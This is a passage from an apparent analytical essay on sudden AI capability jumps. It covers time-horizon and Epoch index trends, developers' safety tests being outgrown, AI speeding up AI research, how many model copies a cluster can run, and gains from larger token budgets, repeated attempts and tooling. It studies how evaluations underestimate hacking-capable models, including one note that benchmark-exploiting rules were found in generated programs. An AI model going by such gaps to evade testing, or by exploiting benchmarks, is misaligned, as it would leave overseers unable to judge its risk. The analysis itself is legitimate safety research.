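Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL works best when a computer can check the answer, so a forecast based on programming tasks could be far too high for work such as choosing a research direction.

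Time horizons can also distort the size of a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. A small improvement in that range can therefore look like a leap. Going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks can't explain the latest gains.

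The newest models are hard to measure, mainly because there are too few hard tasks. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 could have been hardly better than its predecessor, at about five hours, or already past the 40 hours that Cotra had given as a high estimate for December.

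The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. One model's apparent jump is therefore weak evidence of a real jump unless later models confirm it.

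### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many tests on one scale. Each test has an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. Epoch AI explains that a small gain in ability raises the score a lot where the curve is steep. As an invented example, a five-point gain on the index might raise a model's score from 32% to 68% on a test of about its own level, but from 1% to 5% on a much harder one. Combining many tests evens out such effects, so a jump on the whole index is better evidence of a jump in ability than a jump on one test is.

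Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other models improved by 6 points a year. To test whether this change was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. There was no acceleration on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

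Larger hardware budgets helped, because developers were using more RL and more compute at inference. But both changes came at about the same time as the reasoning method, so the data can't show how much each contributed. Larger versions of the older models would probably not have produced the same jump.

Late in 2026 the index rose above that faster trend too. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record and equal to about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The 90% interval for a single score can also be five points wide, as it is for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days, which makes a fluke less likely.

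The higher scores have not yet made the models dependable employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models and four others some of Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar gap inside the laboratories. It compares estimates of the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, and finds that forecasters' estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is expected because real work is messier than test tasks, but with a gap this large, a jump on the index could be a much smaller improvement in practice.

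Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. A degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature, but no scale of AI ability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. On this view, nobody can prove that a five-point rise from 169 is as big as a five-point rise from 140. A laboratory can avoid much of this difficulty by asking a specific question, such as whether the model can now break into a well-defended network.

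### When models outgrew their developers' tests

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for AI research, so those tests could no longer show that the model was below a dangerous level. One test asks a model to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already achieved a 16.5-fold speed-up, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold one. The tests had become too easy over several models, which can be explained without a sudden increase in hardware.

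Anthropic had exhausted its tests, so it relied partly on a survey of its staff. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results, because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

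Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a better candidate for a real jump. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic compared it with earlier models on an internal version of the Epoch index. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its older models and another to its newer ones. Across three choices of where to put the break, the newer line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the older one. The uncertainty was large because few tests were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

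Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, gives a clearer idea of the jump's size. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which had been rising 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was only one point above the trend.

Hacking ability attracted the most attention. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* found the model on trend or a few weeks ahead across the cyber evaluations it compared. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests.

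Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without much help from AI. It kept the details private, though it told outside reviewers more. The research could have included a way to make a larger run work, so hardware remains a possible cause. Opus 4.7's return to the earlier trend line is consistent with a larger run for Mythos Preview, but also with an improvement in method that Opus 4.7 didn't share. Outsiders also can't call the result a failed forecast, because Anthropic began tracking the index in this way only with Mythos Preview.

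Two months later, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tested had solved. METR still judged the improvement to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. A laboratory in this position no longer has a working warning system, even though progress has continued at its usual pace.

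By September, METR was relying even more on what Anthropic told it. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence was one contest to train a small model quickly, a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher.

### AI as a cause of faster progress

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If that is right, models can exceed their old trend even if compute grows no faster than before. A jump by itself is therefore not evidence of a hardware overhang.

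Amodei runs one of these companies, but outside evaluators have since seen some of the evidence. Anthropic shared internal data on training compute, unreleased models and staff productivity with METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called that figure very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) and brought their forecasts forward because of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from that of extra compute.

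Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only public models on the chart, one can argue that there was a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the unreleased internal models fills in the later months and makes the trend look like a continuing acceleration. People outside a laboratory may therefore see a jump where its staff saw steady improvement.

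Doubling the growth rate of effective compute would require software to improve three times as fast, if compute and software each normally supply half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrived at a similar figure of 2.5 to three. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three. Because good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra estimated that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

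Anthropic had been more sceptical in April. Its staff reported becoming about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take about a fortyfold improvement. The difference between about ten and about forty depends largely on how much experiments limit research. If Anthropic's earlier estimate was closer, extra researchers, human or AI, are worth little without chips to test their ideas on, and a large part of any acceleration would still need more hardware.

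## How better software releases power from installed hardware

Better software can also give a laboratory a jump in capability from chips it has owned for years. A better training method produces a more capable model on the same chips. A more efficient way of running models lets those chips run more copies, or lets a small computer do work that used to need a data centre.

### If software is the last missing piece

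Shulman and Sandberg began with a forecast that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and other prominent researchers had made in various forms. The forecast was that processing power beyond the human brain's would become cheap within several decades, that researchers would probably write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. The pace of change after human-level AI arrives depends on whether the hardware or the software is ready first.

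Suppose the software is ready first, but the only machine that can run it costs a billion dollars, so the richest project can run just one human-level AI. If the project's spending stays the same, the number of AIs it can run grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. At the recent rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, that number would double about every 21 months.

Suppose the hardware is ready but the software takes another twelve years. At the same rate, a billion dollars will by then buy about 120 of those machines, so the project can run 120 AIs on the day the software first works. Salamon listed the ease of copying software as one reason AI design might go quickly after that point. *Why early singularities are softer* concludes from this that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

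The distinction is less clear for today's AI because, even if hardware was the last requirement to be met, a computer just big enough to train the first human-level AI could then run a great many copies of it. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from August 2020, gives this as the reason an overhang might matter.

The objection from Bostrom's readers also applies here. If software improves in stages, people will already be using much of the hardware when the last improvement arrives.

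### How many copies a training cluster can run

A short calculation gives the number of copies. Call the numbers that make up a model its parameters, and let N be how many there are. To produce one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. In training it must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much work again. The total is about 6N operations per token, the standard approximation that *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also uses. If D is the number of tokens in the training data, then:

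training = 6 × N × D operations

generating one token = 2 × N operations

tokens the cluster could generate in the time training took = 6ND / 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out, because a bigger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion. (Some models use only part of their network for each token. For those, N counts only the part in use.) If training lasts T seconds and each copy writes s tokens a second, the number of copies is:

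copies = 3D / (T × s)

A cluster that trains a model on 10^13 tokens in 100 days could use it to generate 3 × 10^13 tokens in another 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. That is enough to run about 350,000 copies at once, each producing ten tokens (seven or eight words) a second. If the model could break into well-defended networks, security staff would have to plan for that many simultaneous intruders.

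The result is sensitive to its assumptions:

| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 350,000 |
| A bigger cluster finishes training in 50 days | 700,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute, still within 100 days | 700,000 |
| The developer replaces the model with one a fifth of the size | 1.7 million |
| Inference runs at a quarter of the operations per second that training reached | 87,000 |
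| Each copy writes 100 tokens a second | 35,000 |

Low utilisation is the most common reason for a smaller number of copies. To write each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and its processors often sit idle while they wait. Serving many users together lets them share each fetch, but long conversations take up memory, so fewer users fit on a chip. In Emberson and Sevilla's estimate, described earlier, the same Blackwell chips produced one-fortieth as many tokens a second on very long requests as on fairly short ones. A loss of that size would leave fewer than 9,000 of the 350,000 copies. For this reason, an index of inference hardware listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* rates chips on their memory and their links to other chips as well as on operations per second.

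Long reasoning doesn't change how many copies of a model can run, but each copy produces its answers more slowly. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, 350,000 copies produce only as much answer text as 35,000 copies that answer directly, though the reasoning may well make the answers better.

Smaller replacement models have the opposite effect, letting the same hardware run more copies. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. By the formula, that reduction alone would allow two-thirds more copies.

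Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used measured speeds to make a similar estimate for the whole world. They used forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They got tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Running day and night, the agents using the best models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This is an upper limit on what anyone could release at short notice, since many companies will own those chips, and slow construction could delay their use.

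Running many copies of a model also adds labour more reliably than it adds ability. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a warning that effective compute doesn't distinguish between calculations that can run in parallel and those that must run in sequence. A hundred thousand copies can search a hundred thousand programs for flaws in an afternoon, but they can't do much to speed up a proof in which every step depends on the last. If one copy lacks a necessary skill, so do all the others. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

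### Chess on a 1994 processor

*Measuring hardware overhang* describes a rare attempt to measure how much unused power old hardware holds. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its program was simple by today's standards. The experiment tested how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with a modern program.

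The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess engines, which search through possible moves and score the resulting positions by rules. The author simulated older, slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine during a game, and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines. The author then used old benchmark results to convert each limit into a processor speed, and the speed into a rough calendar year. The author estimated the error in the speeds at about 20%, and the years could be off by two.

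Chess strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. On a 2019 computer running at about 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS), the chess program Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400. Slowed to 68 MIPS, less than a thousandth of that speed, it matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850. Intel's 486-DX4-100, a desktop processor that went on sale in 1994, reached 70 MIPS. With the right program, a desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer did. On a typical 1997 desktop computer, Stockfish 8 would have rated about 3,000, according to the follow-up post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

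The better program's advantage over the engines of the time was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude more compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on the slowest machines, because no program can do much with very little computing power. The author expected later engines to hit the same limit and guessed that the advantage would stay below three orders of magnitude.

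Neural networks did worse on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that judges positions with a neural network, would rate about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium processor, while Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. Leela is the stronger design on modern hardware, but it depends on graphics processors. The author concluded that if advanced AI needs a particular kind of chip, the large stock of older computers may be useless to it, and the overhang will be smaller until factories have made enough of the right chips.

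Memory is a weak point in the main result. Every slowed version of Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory, which the author conceded in a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang* was almost unheard of in a 486 machine. A reader argued that too little memory would not stop a computer from running a neural network, because it could load one layer at a time, though it would run slowly.

It is also difficult to compare old and new chess engines fairly. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a cleaner test that would run the 1995 champion program Fritz on its original hardware, a recent Stockfish on recent hardware, and a modern engine on the old hardware. If the modern engine did no better than Fritz on the old machine, chess programmers would mainly have been learning to use bigger computers. The proposal also warns against comparing an expensive old machine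 with a cheap modern one, which is a problem for any comparison with Deep Blue.

Chess shows that a common, inexpensive machine can do far more than anyone knows how to make it do, but it is poor evidence of how much unused capability today's chips have. The rules of chess are fixed and fit in a few pages, so a program needs little stored knowledge to play well, whereas a language model has to hold a great deal of knowledge in its parameters. The experiment also measured only the computation needed to run a finished program. Programmers had refined Stockfish on modern computers by having versions of it play each other in huge numbers of games. A programmer in 1994 couldn't have done that on a 486, so nobody at the time could have discovered the machine's unused capability that way.

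### The falling price of a given ability

For language models, the closest thing to such a measurement is price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

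The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall is therefore lost profit rather than more work from the same chips. Hardware also gets cheaper. Dividing the overall 13-fold yearly fall by 1.49, to account for the 49% yearly improvement in chips, leaves a little under ninefold, which still includes the effect of competition.

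*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, then dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It found that algorithms improved about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with an Epoch AI estimate and a guess by Amodei, which put the improvement at three- to fourfold a year. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the Epoch AI figure is about the compute needed to train a model and the price study is about the cost of running one, and these need not improve at the same speed.

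If software efficiency improves threefold a year, chips that can run 1,000 copies of a model at a given level of ability could run 3,000 a year later. If it improves ninefold, they could run 9,000. These copies would be no more capable than the originals. *GATE* cautions that algorithmic progress may cut the cost of existing abilities faster than it adds new ones, so a 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean that the best models have improved as much as they would with 13 times the compute.

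Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that, adjusted for quality, they roughly halved each year. Buyers may not notice any saving, because the price per completed task stopped falling as reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's estimate is smaller than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall partly because Zhu built an index of prices across the market, while they looked for the cheapest model that could do the job. The cheapest option is the better guide to an overhang, which concerns what people could do with their chips, whether or not they have switched. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the index by about 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a yearly fall of 0.73, so any figure based on benchmark scores deserves a wide margin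 of error.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A single yearly rate implies that a better algorithm helps every training run by the same factor, large or small. Some algorithms don't work that way. In the scaling law from the previous section, the part of the loss that compute can remove is a × C^(−b). An algorithm that lowers a and leaves b alone saves the same proportion of compute at every size. One that raises b makes the loss fall faster as runs grow, and the saving is:

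gain(C) = k × C^(1 − b_old / b_new)

Here C is the compute the old algorithm would need, and k is a constant. If b rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the gain grows with the cube root of C. Each thousandfold increase in C makes the gain ten times larger, so an algorithm that cuts the compute needed by a factor of three in a small experiment would cut it by a factor of thirty in a run a thousand times the size.

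Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and found that most raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

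They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the size of 2023's training runs gave a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data added another factor of 3.7, and everything else added 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the total gain over those years might be only a factor of 20. On these figures, the gain roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

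If that is right, old and small computers hold less unused capability than the chess result suggests. Stockfish kept most of its advantage on a 1994 desktop computer, but the Transformer would lose most of its advantage on a small machine. A new algorithm like the Transformer would release the most capability on the largest clusters.

The evidence for the large figure is thin. The biggest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusion extrapolates the LSTM results across more than five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope becomes a large one. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most software progress. Models have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this improvement more easily than algorithms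 that need ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress of all kinds is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Other research finds large software gains for small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. This is 2.8 orders of magnitude, close to the upper end of the chess result. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it studied. At the frontier, however, most of the progress came from greater training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold.

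These results are easier to reconcile if some of the progress in small models comes from large ones. A distilled model learns from a bigger model's answers, and developers use large models to write or filter training data. The small model then looks very efficient because the compute used to train its teacher isn't counted. Stockfish benefited from modern computers in much the same way. An old machine may therefore have a lot of unused capability that people can use only after somebody with a much bigger machine has done the most compute-intensive work.

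Developers can also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. An inefficient laboratory that learned a competitor's methods, through a publication, a new employee or a theft, could multiply its effective compute by up to that factor without buying more chips.

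Researchers are still finding algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, though the known gains are modest. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports that the best new design reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP, and that the saving grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such methods are easy to miss because they may help little in a small experiment or even make a small model worse.

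A laboratory with a large cluster can therefore underestimate how capable its next model will be. Its researchers might try a new method in a small run, see a threefold saving, and tell the safety staff to expect a model equivalent to one trained with three times the usual compute. If the method changes b as in the example above, and the full run is a thousand times larger, the staff should have prepared for a model equivalent to thirty times the usual compute. Testing the method at several sizes would show the saving growing before the laboratory committed its chips to the full run.

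## How a finished model gains abilities after testing

A model can show unexpected abilities after a laboratory has trained, tested and released it. Suppose the laboratory has its model try to break into a test network and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens. The model fails, so the laboratory releases it with ordinary safeguards. A few months later a customer gives the model, whose parameters have not changed, better tools and twenty times as many tokens, and it gets in.

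In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call improvements like this non-model gains because they don't come from a better base model. They describe three kinds. Inference gain comes from spending more compute while the model runs. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, instructions and programs that coordinate several copies, and from a little extra training for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. People often combine these gains, as the customer did by adding both tools and tokens.

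The paper also lists gains that may matter later. A model could control a robot, keep learning after its release, or behave differently once huge numbers of AI systems interact.

### Longer attempts

Anyone who can pay for a model's output can buy more of it, so inference gain is available to almost everyone, though the buyer has to pay for it again with every task. Extra inference did little for early language models, but it became much more useful once developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

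Some of the best measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks, using 80% reliability instead of METR's 50%. The horizon was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress, so a laboratory that tested only with the smaller budget could underestimate its own model by more than a year of progress.

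The token budget also affects the apparent pace of progress. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

Other kinds of work benefit less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led from AISI, compared the token budgets testers normally use with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though the study used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, increasing it from 16,000 to ten million tokens added 0.3 points.

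A model that fails a task after running out of tokens might still have failed with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model reached its token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but a substantially larger budget hardly improved its success rate.

Token use has also risen partly because bigger jobs take more work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates this from spending more compute on a job of the same size. AISI's data fit the distinction. Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed more of them for tasks that take people longer, with millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A test with a small budget may therefore stop a model partway through a job it could have finished. The laboratory would then underestimate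 the model, even though a larger budget would not make it any cleverer.

### Repeated attempts

A user can also spend the extra compute on separate attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. These figures assume that p is the same for every task. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if tasks differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula gives an upper limit on the average chance of success. In the right-hand column below, the average p is still 2%, but the model has a 4% chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the other half.

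| Attempts | Every task has a 2% chance | Half have 4%, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

All these figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That is reasonable when it is clear which attempt worked, as in breaking into a network or writing a program that has to pass a thorough set of tests. For most questions, though, somebody has to pick one answer without knowing which is right.

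Voting, or taking the most common answer from many attempts, can be less accurate than making a single attempt. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time, the same wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered other wrong answers the rest of the time. Twenty attempts will include the right answer about 99% of the time, but a vote over a thousand attempts will almost always select the wrong answer.

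Experiments have found a large gap of this kind. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), sixteen attempts included the right answer to 79% of the problems that a single answer had missed. Yet the selection method captured only 29% of the possible improvement over voting on one set of hard problems, and 13% on another. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work on mathematics, code and formal proofs in which the chance of producing a right answer kept rising with more attempts, while the accuracy of voting and trained checkers levelled off well below it. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) explains that a very large number of attempts can even do harm if the checker is imperfect, because some may produce worse answers that the checker scores highly.

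One long attempt may also be better than many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. This raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, presumably because each attempt had too few tokens.

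### The same model on more chips

A hundred attempts cost a hundred times as much as one, so the price of compute determines how much of this ability people can use. A user who can afford ten attempts at the task with a 2% chance of success has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year and cloud providers pass on the saving, the same money will buy 22 attempts with the same model in two years, for a 36% chance of success, and 49 attempts in four years, for a 63% chance.

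The 13-fold yearly fall in price described earlier would give a much faster rise, but it comes partly from replacing old models with cheaper ones. The price of running an unchanged model can fall only through better chips, more efficient ways of running it and lower profit margins. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which came out in 2016. If the cost-effectiveness of chips grows by 49% a year, better chips alone would take seven and a half years to make 50 million tokens as cheap as 2.5 million are today.

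A sudden jump is more likely to come from somebody who already has the chips. If the laboratory had been rationing usage, and its new data centre let it raise the limits twentyfold, its customers could gain the equivalent of AISI's 13 months of progress within days, at least on hacking tasks, without the laboratory training anything. A hardware overhang can therefore produce a jump through inference as well as through a larger training run, and the safety staff may have no new model to prompt another round of tests.

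### Tools and programs around the model

A systems gain requires designing and testing a better setup for the model. This takes skill and some inference compute, but far less money than training a large model, so small companies and individual programmers can do it. When one publishes a design that works, others can copy it for free.

Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gives a model a code browser and a debugger so it can look for software flaws. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Outside groups have since built their own systems for finding flaws automatically.

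In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a setup can improve a model's accuracy on questions about what the characters in a story know, believe or want. They gave a strong model 5% of the questions with their answers and asked it to build a program that would help a weaker model with the rest. The best program raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy across four sets of questions from 49% to 91%, without retraining.

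Most of the gain came from reducing the weaker model's work. The programs sorted questions by type, enforced a strict answer format and passed much of the reasoning to ordinary code. On one of the four sets, the best programs included rules that could exploit how the questions were built, so a high score there is weak evidence of understanding people. The result is better evidence of what the whole system can do than of hidden ability in GPT-5.4-mini. Safety often depends on the whole system, since a break-in does the same damage whether the model or the code around it did the difficult part.

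### Data and equipment the developer lacks

Asset gain is available only to those who hold the asset. A government might combine a model with secret research, undisclosed software flaws or a specialised laboratory. The asset may have been very expensive to create, but connecting it to a model can be cheap. The developer can't test the combination unless the government cooperates, and tests with one government's secrets may reveal little about what the model could do with another's.

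That secrecy also makes asset gain hard to measure. Goemans and colleagues rely on evidence that special data can be worth as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. This evidence probably comes from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model trained further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. Ordinary data cleaning often removes the symbols from equations, but Minerva's developers kept them. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two difficult mathematics and science tests.

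Minerva is an imperfect stand-in for a model given extra training on secret government data, because scientific papers aren't secret and Minerva's extra training took about a tenth as much compute as the original run. It shows that the right data can matter more than model size in a narrow field, but not how much any particular government's data would add.

### Measuring gains in training compute

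The thousandfold figure comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted a common unit for improvements as different as a calculator and a new way of phrasing questions. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

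compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs as well without the addition. A gain of 5 means the improved model performs like one trained with five times the compute. The largest training runs grow by about that factor in a year.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They could often find only a minimum value for a gain. For example, if a small model with a new tool beats a plain model that took 20 times as much compute to train, the gain is more than 20. Most of the additions they examined had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20.

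| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original run | Inference cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | 1 to over 20, depending on the task | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
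| A trained checker that picks from 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Measuring an improvement by the extra training compute needed to match it can overstate the improvement. On a test where extra training compute hardly helps, even a small improvement counts as an enormous gain. Fitting a simple curve to Minerva's results gave a factor of 1,700 on one mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of the estimates produced this way were implausibly high. Researchers may also choose tests on which their methods do especially well. The gains from different methods probably can't be multiplied together, since two methods may fix the same weakness. The measure has no meaning for tasks that a plain model can't do at all, which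 include many agent tasks.

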